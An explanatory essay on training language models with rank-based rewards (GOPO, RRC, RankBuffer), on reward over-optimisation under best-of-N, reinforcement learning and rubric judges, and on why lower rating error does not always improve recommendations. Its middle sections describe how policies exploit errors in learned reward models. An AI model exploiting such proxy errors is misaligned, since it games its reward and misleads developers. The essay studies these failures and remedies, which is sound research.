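Developers usually train a reward model to put pairs of answers in the right order, but policy-gradient training also uses the gaps between its scores. If the order is more reliable than the gaps, a developer could train the policy only on each answer's rank among the answers to the same prompt. Several methods published in 2026 do this, and in most of the published comparisons they produce better policies than training on scores. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using ranks, because the methods also change either the size of the training steps or the reward model's task.

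### From scores to advantages

In a group of G answers to the same prompt, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's scores. If all the scores are the same, the group gives no training signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the average squared advantage is always 1.

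Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace this formula and keep the rest of GRPO. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the best answer an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others equally spaced values in between:

A_i = 2 − 4(k_i − 1)/(G − 1)

where k_i is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best. The table compares the two formulas for four answers, three of them almost tied.

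| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| 0.10 | −1.73 | −2 |

Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes neither column. Other increasing transformations don't change the GOPO advantages either, so it doesn't matter how far an outlier is from the other scores. If the worst score fell from 0.10 to −10, the GRPO advantages of the top two answers would differ by 0.002 instead of 0.03, while their GOPO advantages would stay the same. In a group of 64 answers, a single outlier can have a GRPO advantage of almost 8, but a GOPO advantage never exceeds 2.

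But GOPO makes the third answer less likely, even though that answer scores almost as high as the best one. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that GRPO already depends on the reward model to rank the answers in a group correctly. GOPO depends more on that ranking being correct. If the reward model swaps the top two answers, their advantages change by 0.03 under GRPO and by 1.33 under GOPO. Such swaps are likely, because near-ties are the hardest pairs to order from noisy comparisons.

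If the order of near-ties is random, the mistakes average out, so the ranks add noise to training but don't change its direction. Over many similar groups, each of the three good answers would get an average GOPO advantage of 0.67 and the bad one −2, which is the same three-to-one ratio as under GRPO. A consistent bias is more dangerous because it doesn't average out. If the reward model always scores longer answers 0.01 higher, GOPO turns this small preference into a strong push towards length. GRPO does the same when all the scores in a group are close, but not when one bad answer makes the standard deviation large.

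Ranks also don't show how much better a standout answer is than the rest. When four answers score 0.90, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, GRPO makes only the first more likely, while GOPO also gives the second an advantage of 0.67. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains a language model to write jokes, at first kept GRPO's formula because a few jokes had much higher ratings than the rest, and ranks would have discarded how strongly those jokes were preferred.

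GOPO also always makes half of the group's answers more likely, even if every answer is bad. GRPO can also reinforce bad answers, because an answer only has to beat the group's average. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, found that this often happens when the reward gives partial credit. Their remedy is a baseline with a minimum quality threshold, which requires knowing how good an answer is, not just its rank.

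### The GOPO experiments

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to chat. At each step, they sampled 8 answers to each of 128 prompts and scored the answers with a public reward model, usually Skywork. GOPO and GRPO used the same reward model and learning rate.

GOPO consistently got higher scores from the reward model than GRPO, on both the training prompts and new ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached GRPO's final score on new prompts after 100 of 200 steps in summarisation and 125 of 200 in chat. With the smallest model, it did so after 250 of 500 steps in summarisation. The reward model is the proxy that both methods were trained to maximise, so these scores show faster optimisation but not necessarily better answers.

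Choi and colleagues used GPT-5 as a separate judge to compare answers from the two policies on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity. The table shows the share of comparisons that GOPO won after equal numbers of steps, averaged over the published results for all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Policy | Summarisation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
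| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

GOPO has an advantage over GRPO, but it is modest, especially in chat, and at some checkpoints GOPO won only 46% of the comparisons. Choi and colleagues also compared GRPO's final policies with the early GOPO checkpoints that had just matched their reward, and GOPO won 50% to 53% of the time. The two methods may therefore pass through similar policies during training, with GOPO reaching them sooner.

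A third test used no learned judges. The researchers trained the smallest model to follow instructions and evaluated it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GOPO reached higher scores than GRPO and did so earlier.

### Would a higher learning rate do the same?

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. Their average square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

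which is about 1.71 for groups of 8, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient has a squared size that is larger by the same factor, assuming that the noise from different answers is uncorrelated. The KL divergence caused by one small step also grows roughly with the square of the gradient. This fits their observation that GOPO policies move away from the starting model faster.

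They also suggest that GRPO's gradients tend to grow with group size, while GOPO's remain bounded. But their bound for GOPO assumes that each answer's contribution to the gradient is bounded before weighting, and under that assumption GRPO's gradients are bounded too. The average square of the GRPO advantages is 1, so their average absolute value can't exceed 1.

These larger advantages may explain part of GOPO's speed. If GRPO used ranks in place of scores, its advantages would be GOPO's divided by about 1.31, the square root of 1.71. GOPO therefore both replaces scores with ranks and multiplies the resulting advantages by 1.31. In plain gradient ascent, the multiplication has the same effect as a 31% higher learning rate and a 24% weaker KL penalty. If progress depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, the multiplication alone would save about 24% of the steps, which could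 explain roughly half to two-thirds of the 38% to 50% savings listed above.

This is only a rough estimate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts its step size to the typical size of the gradient, so it would cancel much of the multiplication and leave mainly the weaker penalty. Since both methods used the same learning rate, the experiments can't separate the effect of the ranks from that of larger steps. A better test would tune the learning rate and the penalty for each method, or compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

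### Ranks in evolution strategies

Rank-based training is much older than language models. An evolution strategy optimises a design, such as the shape of a wing, by sampling candidates from a probability distribution, measuring their quality and shifting the distribution towards the better ones. In *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011), the update has the same form as a policy gradient, with each candidate weighted by its rank. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, so that choosing different weights doesn't also change the effective learning rate. A similar rule would have made the comparison between GOPO and GRPO easier to interpret.

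The main reason for using ranks was robustness. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that a few extreme values can distort the gradient and make the search settle too early on a poor solution. Its weighting ignores the worse half of the candidates and gives the better half weights that rise with rank. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes evenly spaced ranks as a common choice and standardised scores as an alternative. Up to a constant, these are the formulas of GOPO and GRPO respectively.

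The mismatch between a learned proxy and the optimiser that uses it also arose in evolution strategies. When measuring a candidate requires a slow simulation, engineers train a faster model, called a surrogate, to predict the result. In 2004, Thomas Runarsson pointed out that evolutionary algorithms need only an accurate ranking from a surrogate, and in 2006 he tried training one on the order of the candidates. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, developed this idea for CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that depends only on ranks. Fitting the surrogate to the order avoids the sensitivity to the objective's scale that fitting it to values would reintroduce.

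They tested this on a standard function and on its fourth root, which ranks all candidates identically. In four dimensions, the best surrogate fitted to values made CMA-ES 6.0 times faster on the original function but only 2.9 times faster on the fourth root. The rank-based surrogate made it 3.0 times faster on the original and 3.6 times faster on the fourth root. Fitting values therefore worked better when the function's shape suited the regression, in this case a quadratic, and worse when it did not. The rank-based surrogate did poorly on a function with many local optima, where it tended to make the search settle too early.

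Loshchilov and colleagues changed the surrogate to suit a rank-based optimiser. GOPO instead changes the optimiser to suit a reward model trained on comparisons.

### Rewards from judges that compare answers

A reward model can compare answers without scoring them. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two or more answers, often writes out its reasoning, and picks the best. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such comparisons and reported better results than with reward models that give a single score.

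A generative reward model usually scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the verdict that the answer is better than the reference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that these probabilities make poor rewards, because the written reasoning often determines the verdict before the model states it. In a related model that judged one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they did little to distinguish answers of similar quality.

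Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) uses only the verdicts, and GRPO then normalises the resulting rewards. It has two versions. Self-competitive ranking compares every pair of answers in the group and rewards each answer in proportion to its number of wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, the algorithm searches for an order that conflicts with as few of them as possible. Anchor-guided ranking compares each answer with a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, called anchors, and counts how many it beats. Either version can collect each verdict several times and take the majority.

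Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with groups of 8 answers and 8 anchors. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a separate judge, GPT-5, picks the policy's answers over those of an older GPT-4 model. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Redux | Training time |
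|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 55.4% | |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2% | 52.7% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8% | 51.4% | 10.5 hours |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | 55.1% | 13.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4% | 55.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Self-competitive, 8 votes | 40.0% | 57.3% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided, 8 votes | 41.3% | 56.9% | 11.8 hours |

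On MMLU-Redux, rankings without voting mainly avoided the losses that the other rewards caused. On AlpacaEval 2, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and equal numbers of queries, self-competitive ranking scored 36.4%, compared with 30.1% for averaging the probabilities and 32.8% for taking a majority of them, so extra computation by the judge doesn't explain the improvement. Larger steps don't explain it either, because GRPO's normalisation gives all these rewards the same average squared advantage.

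Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the order is not sufficient, because the gap between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality. They claim that counting wins achieves this. But when the verdicts are consistent, neighbouring answers differ by exactly one win. The alternatives A to D, with utilities of 10, 9, 2 and 0, would have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which are evenly spaced like GOPO's advantages. Anchors can produce unequal gaps, but the size of a gap depends on how many anchors lie between two answers, not on how much better one answer is.

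Comparing all pairs in a group of 8 answers takes 28 verdicts, while comparing each answer with 8 anchors takes 64. The anchor version needs fewer verdicts only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as answers, so its shorter training time in this experiment must have another cause.

### Reusing earlier judgements

*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the number of judge calls by keeping an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt, initially four. The judge sees the whole list and places each new answer in it with one call. If several new answers land in the same interval, another call ranks them. The method converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, which GRPO then normalises. New answers join the list if they fall beyond either end or in a crowded interval, and old ones leave if no new answers land near them for three passes through the data.

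The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained for 200 steps on 1,000 prompts. In the GRPO baseline, the judge rated each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with separate ratings | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| RRC, self-competitive | 57.7 | 104,000 | 201 million |
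| RRC, anchor-guided | 51.6 | 219,000 | 201 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |

RankBuffer came close to the best ranking method while using less than half the tokens, though it used 3.5 times as many as separate ratings. The token count for anchor-guided RRC is probably a mistake, since it is the same as the other version's despite twice as many calls.

Anchor-guided RRC did worse than GRPO in this test, but it was one of the best methods in the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. The anchors may explain the difference, because this test used seven fixed answers from a public dataset instead of answers from the starting policy. Once a policy beats nearly all the anchors, its answers get almost equal rewards. The policy seems to have surpassed the original answers in RankBuffer's lists. By the end of training, 82% of the entries in the top tenth of the quality scale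 were policy answers that had beaten everything on the list when they were added.

The same judge model produced the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases. The comparison with GRPO also changes two things at once: the judge compares answers instead of rating them separately, and the rewards are evenly spaced. Converting the separate ratings to ranks would show how much the spacing contributes.

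In one ablation, RankBuffer skipped the second call and gave all answers in the same interval an equal rank, and its average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3. This suggests that separating answers of similar quality helped, although the same judge both separated the answers and produced the scores.

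## Why does a proxy that ranks well on average fail when it is optimised hard?

An optimiser searches for the answers the proxy ranks highest. A few bad answers among them hardly change rank accuracy, which averages over all pairs, but the optimiser can end up selecting those bad answers.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad, and the proxy scores these above all the others but otherwise orders answers perfectly. It then misorders a random pair only if exactly one of the two answers is bad. The probability of this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so the proxy ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. But best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever at least one of its N draws is bad. For N = 100, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

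Suppose also that the bad answers have a true utility of 0 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average true utility of the chosen answer is 0.99^N × N/(N + 1). It rises from 0.495 for a single draw to 0.82 for N = 10, then falls to 0.36 for N = 100. From N = 69 onwards, best-of-N does worse than taking a single answer at random, although the chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation.

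### Where the errors are

The answers that any imperfect proxy ranks highest tend to be overrated, because an answer can get a high score by being good or by being overestimated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the score is the true utility plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 above the mean has an expected true utility only 2 above the mean.

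This noisy proxy orders only 75% of pairs correctly, yet using it to choose from more answers always improves the result on average. The proxy with 98% accuracy eventually does worse than picking at random as the number of answers grows, because its errors are all among the answers it scores highest.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a formula. If Q(u) is the average true utility of answers at percentile u of the proxy's scores, the average true utility of best-of-N is

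V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

where u runs from 0 to 1. The weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the top as N grows, and at N = 64 nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, which means that over some range, answers with higher scores are worse on average.

The same holds for training with a KL penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares proxies that reverse the order of the best answers with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. A proxy that reverses either the top or the bottom half has a rank accuracy of 75%, since a quarter of all pairs lie within the reversed half. As the penalty weakens, a policy trained on the proxy with the top half reversed moves towards the median answer, which is no better than a typical answer from the starting policy, while a policy trained on the proxy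 with the bottom half reversed moves towards the best answer.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these pairs to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the ground-truth reward.

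They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. The ground-truth reward, relative to the starting policy, followed two curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

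Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher ground-truth rewards. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, though its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

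Independent normal noise in the proxy would make true quality rise less than the proxy predicts, but it can't explain why quality falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### What newer experiments confirm and revise

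The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a ground-truth model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest ground-truth reward that best-of-N reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Growth is slow in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons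 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Their theory treats the true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by at most about 0.7, which for best-of-N corresponds to doubling N.

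This limit explains why gains stop, but not why the true reward falls. In the part of the proof that shows what a policy can achieve, the proxy's score is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Each policy's expected true reward then equals its proxy reward, so optimising harder doesn't hurt on average. If the true reward falls, the proxy's top scores are higher than the evidence justifies. Correcting them can also change the ranking, because scores based on little evidence should move furthest towards the average.

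Over-optimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that changed with the policy could.

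Best-of-N with moderate N fails less often. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming, where one reward model did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, were harmful at any N above 1.

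Ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as a direct measurement of the top eighth at predicting where a lower N would help. By either measure, a randomly chosen case where a lower N helped looked riskier than a randomly chosen case where it didn't at least 97% of the time. In these data, the reward models that misjudged the top answers were mostly the ones that ranked poorly overall, but the 1% example shows that a model can rank well overall and still misjudge the top answers.

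### How low error can lead to high regret

A low average error in the proxy's values on the training data doesn't rule out over-optimisation either. Suppose the proxy's mean squared error is ε² when answers come from the starting policy. An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to this average, so its error can be as large as ε/√q. If ε = 0.01 and q is one in a million, the error can be 10. If q is the probability of the rarest answer, no error exceeds ε/√q, so the true utility of the answer the proxy scores highest is at most 2ε/√q below that of the best answer.

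If the training data cover every answer, a low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error required depends on how rare the rarest answer is. For any fixed error above zero, some data distribution makes a bad answer so rare that the proxy can overrate it badly without exceeding that error. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general results of this kind in 2024 and called the problem error–regret mismatch. They also showed that it can persist when training penalises changes to the policy.

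Best-of-N limits the damage because it makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. On average, the proxy overestimates the chosen answer by at most about ε√(N/2), or 7ε for N = 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret is at least 0.17ε√N, so growth with the square root of N is sometimes unavoidable.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that learned reward functions that had worked for the policy trained alongside them could fail to train a new policy from scratch.

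### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty strongly discourages a policy from giving unusual answers most of the time, but barely discourages it from giving a very unusual answer occasionally. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the proxy overrates that answer by 1,000, the policy's expected proxy score rises by about 10.

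Whether such opportunities exist depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while its true utility is hardly any higher.

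In each row of the table, the policy raises the probability of an error larger than t to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the expected proxy reward.

| Error size t | New probability | KL cost if the original probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can exploit larger errors with less change to its behaviour. In the last row, it behaves as before 99.99% of the time, so its average true utility barely changes, but its proxy reward is very high.

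The proxy fails because of the numerical values of its scores. An increasing transformation that caps the scores removes the problem without changing the order of any two answers. For example, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference answer as a reward, and this logarithm can't exceed zero.

Best-of-N is less exposed to this failure because it uses only the order of the scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that it avoids the severe form for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. But heavy-tailed errors also affect the order, since the very highest scores mostly belong to answers with huge errors. Gui and colleagues show that if true utility is bounded and independent of these errors, best-of-N's average utility eventually falls back to that of a random answer as N grows.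 With normally distributed errors, it keeps improving.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for sequences of text that the larger model overrated. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only 0.03. Even where heavy tails exist, policy-gradient training may not find the policies in the proof, because answers that the policy almost never gives have little effect on training, as Shang and colleagues showed.

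### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility to any level. However, they doubt that real errors are independent. The errors in the 1% example clearly aren't, because all the large overestimates belong to bad answers.

A proxy can fail simply because its scores for incorrect answers are more spread out than its scores for correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider normally distributed scores for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer then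 outscores an incorrect one 80% of the time, and best-of-2 returns a correct answer 65% of the time. At N = 1,000, best-of-N is right only about half the time, no better than a single draw, and its accuracy tends to zero as N grows further.

### Fresh comparisons

If the proxy fails on answers missing from its training data, developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that, if α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d, splitting the optimisation into k rounds raises the final reward by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

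In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated ground truth. In the first round, the ground-truth reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A proxy trained only on the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

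Comparisons between excellent answers are especially useful, but a weak policy rarely produces excellent answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers from stronger models and asked a language model to add rubric criteria that distinguished them. On medical questions, the policy trained with a rubric based on the prompt alone beat a reference model 22% of the time. The win rate was 34% when the rubric also drew on four varied pairs of excellent answers.

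### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method showed any over-optimisation in best-of-N, even with N = 12,500. Ensembles improved the final ground-truth reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

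Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results depend on the models making different mistakes. If each of five reward models independently overrated 1% of the answers, all five would overrate the same answer only once in ten billion. But if they all overrated the same 1%, even the lowest score for those answers would be too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models do share errors, and that policies exploited these even when an ensemble was used. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, averaging removes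 independent errors, but the policy still converges to the one that a shared bias favours.

### Stopping early

In the 1% example, stopping at N = 10 avoids nearly all of the harm, but the developer has to know where the peak is. Gui and colleagues located it by using answers with known correctness to choose a limit on N with half of the data, then tested the limit on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with bad top scores, and by 0.85 points across all 65.

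Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and estimates the N at which the top incorrect score will match the top correct score. In the example with unequal spreads, their formula gives N = 90, which is cautious because the top scores are not equal until about 1,000. The rule would mislead if incorrect answers had the higher mean.

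In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but didn't improve the ground-truth reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the difference between the proxy and the true reward as an angle, and derives a stopping rule for developers who can put an upper bound on that angle. If the proxy is closer to the true reward than the bound assumes, the rule can stop training too early and lose true reward.

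Yang and colleagues tried to make longer training safe by randomly removing 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, removing about half raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the run without this change peaked at 67.5% around step 200, so stopping there would have helped more. Finding that peak required the stronger judge, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

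## Why do more accurate rating predictions not always give better recommendations?

A recommender system, like best-of-N, uses only its highest scores. A film service may predict ratings for thousands of films and show the ten with the highest predictions, but the usual measure of accuracy averages the prediction error over every film that somebody rated. That average error can fall while the ten recommendations get worse.

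Early researchers treated ratings as a stand-in for utility (Castells and Jannach, *Recommender Systems*, 2023). GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, used the ratings of like-minded readers to predict how a reader would rate an article. For the Netflix Prize, a competition that began in October 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings and judged all methods by their root mean squared error (RMSE) on ratings that the entrants had not seen (Koren and Bell, *Collaborative Filtering*).

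### Two tasks and their measures

In rating prediction, the system estimates how many stars a user would give each film. In top-N recommendation, it chooses N films to show. The user sees the films but often not the predicted stars, so only the order near the top matters.

Recall at N measures the second task. It is the share of a user's relevant items, such as films they would give five stars, that appear among the first N. It ignores the order within those N. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more credit for relevant items near the top. If rel(k) is 1 when the item in position k is relevant and 0 otherwise, then

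DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(1 + k)

NDCG adds 1 for a relevant item in first place, 0.63 for one in second and 0.5 for one in third. It then divides the total by the highest total any order could reach, so a perfect list scores 1. NDCG at N counts only the first N positions.

For example, a service might replace an old model with a new one for a viewer who would give five stars to three of six films.

| Film | Viewer's rating | Old model | New model |
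|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| C | 5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| D | 4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| E | 4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| F | 1 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| RMSE | | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Top three | | A, B, C | D, A, E |
| Recall at 3 | | 1 | 0.33 |
| NDCG at 3 | | 1 | 0.30 |

The new model almost halves the error, but it shows only one of the viewer's three favourites. Film F accounts for 88% of the old model's squared error, and neither model would have shown it.

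### How a popularity list matched a sophisticated model

*Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin, 2010) found that improving RMSE often did not make recommendations more accurate. According to Naranjo's *Recommender Algorithms*, a student paper that describes the study, the researchers used the Netflix data, with 480,189 users and 17,770 films, and a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 6,040 users, 3,883 films and a million ratings.

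They held back a small share of the ratings and kept the five-star ones as test cases. For each test case, they drew 1,000 random films the user had not rated and assumed these were irrelevant. Each method then ranked all 1,001 films and scored a hit if the five-star film was in the top N. A random order would score a hit at N = 10 about 1% of the time. The table shows the share of test cases that were hits on MovieLens.

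| Method | How it ranks films | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AsySVD | By ratings predicted from hidden factors | 0.28 |
| TopPop | By number of ratings, in the same order for everyone | 0.29 |
| NNCosNgbr | By total similarity to films the user rated well | 0.44 |
| PureSVD | By hidden factors, with missing ratings set to zero | 0.52 |

On one dataset, AsySVD did no better than a list of the most-rated films, although it is a sophisticated method with an RMSE of 0.900 on Netflix. The two best methods on that dataset don't predict ratings, so they have no RMSE. PureSVD, the better of the two, also came first on Netflix. Among the methods that predict ratings, however, lower error did go with better recommendations on Netflix. SVD++, which had the lowest RMSE (0.891), and AsySVD both beat the popularity list, which in turn beat a neighbourhood method with an RMSE of 0.941.

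The test also favoured popular films. A film with 50,000 five-star ratings is a hundred times as likely to be a test case as one with 500, but no more likely to be drawn as one of the 1,000 others. When the researchers removed the most popular films from the test, TopPop's recall fell sharply, while PureSVD still led with about 0.40. A place in the top 10 of 1,001 films also corresponds roughly to a place in the top 178 of Netflix's full catalogue, far more films than a screen can show. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022), in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, avoid tests on sampled items for this kind of reason, citing later work that found such tests unreliable.

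*Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) compared two advanced methods with two simple ones and found no correlation between RMSE and precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant, although four methods are too few to establish much. It still considers RMSE suitable for helping someone decide about a particular film, where the predicted rating is what the person needs.

### Why the two measures come apart

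A model can improve its RMSE without changing any user's recommendations. Suppose one user's ratings average 2.5 stars and another's average 4.5, and a model predicts an average of 3.5 for both. Lowering all of the first user's predictions by 1 and raising all of the second's by 1 reduces the mean squared error by 1, but both users still see the same films in the same order.

RMSE also gives the same weight to an error on a film that nobody will be shown as to an error on a film at the top of the ranking. In the example, correcting film F's predicted rating from 3.5 to 1.2 stars makes the rating predictions more accurate but does not help choose the top three.

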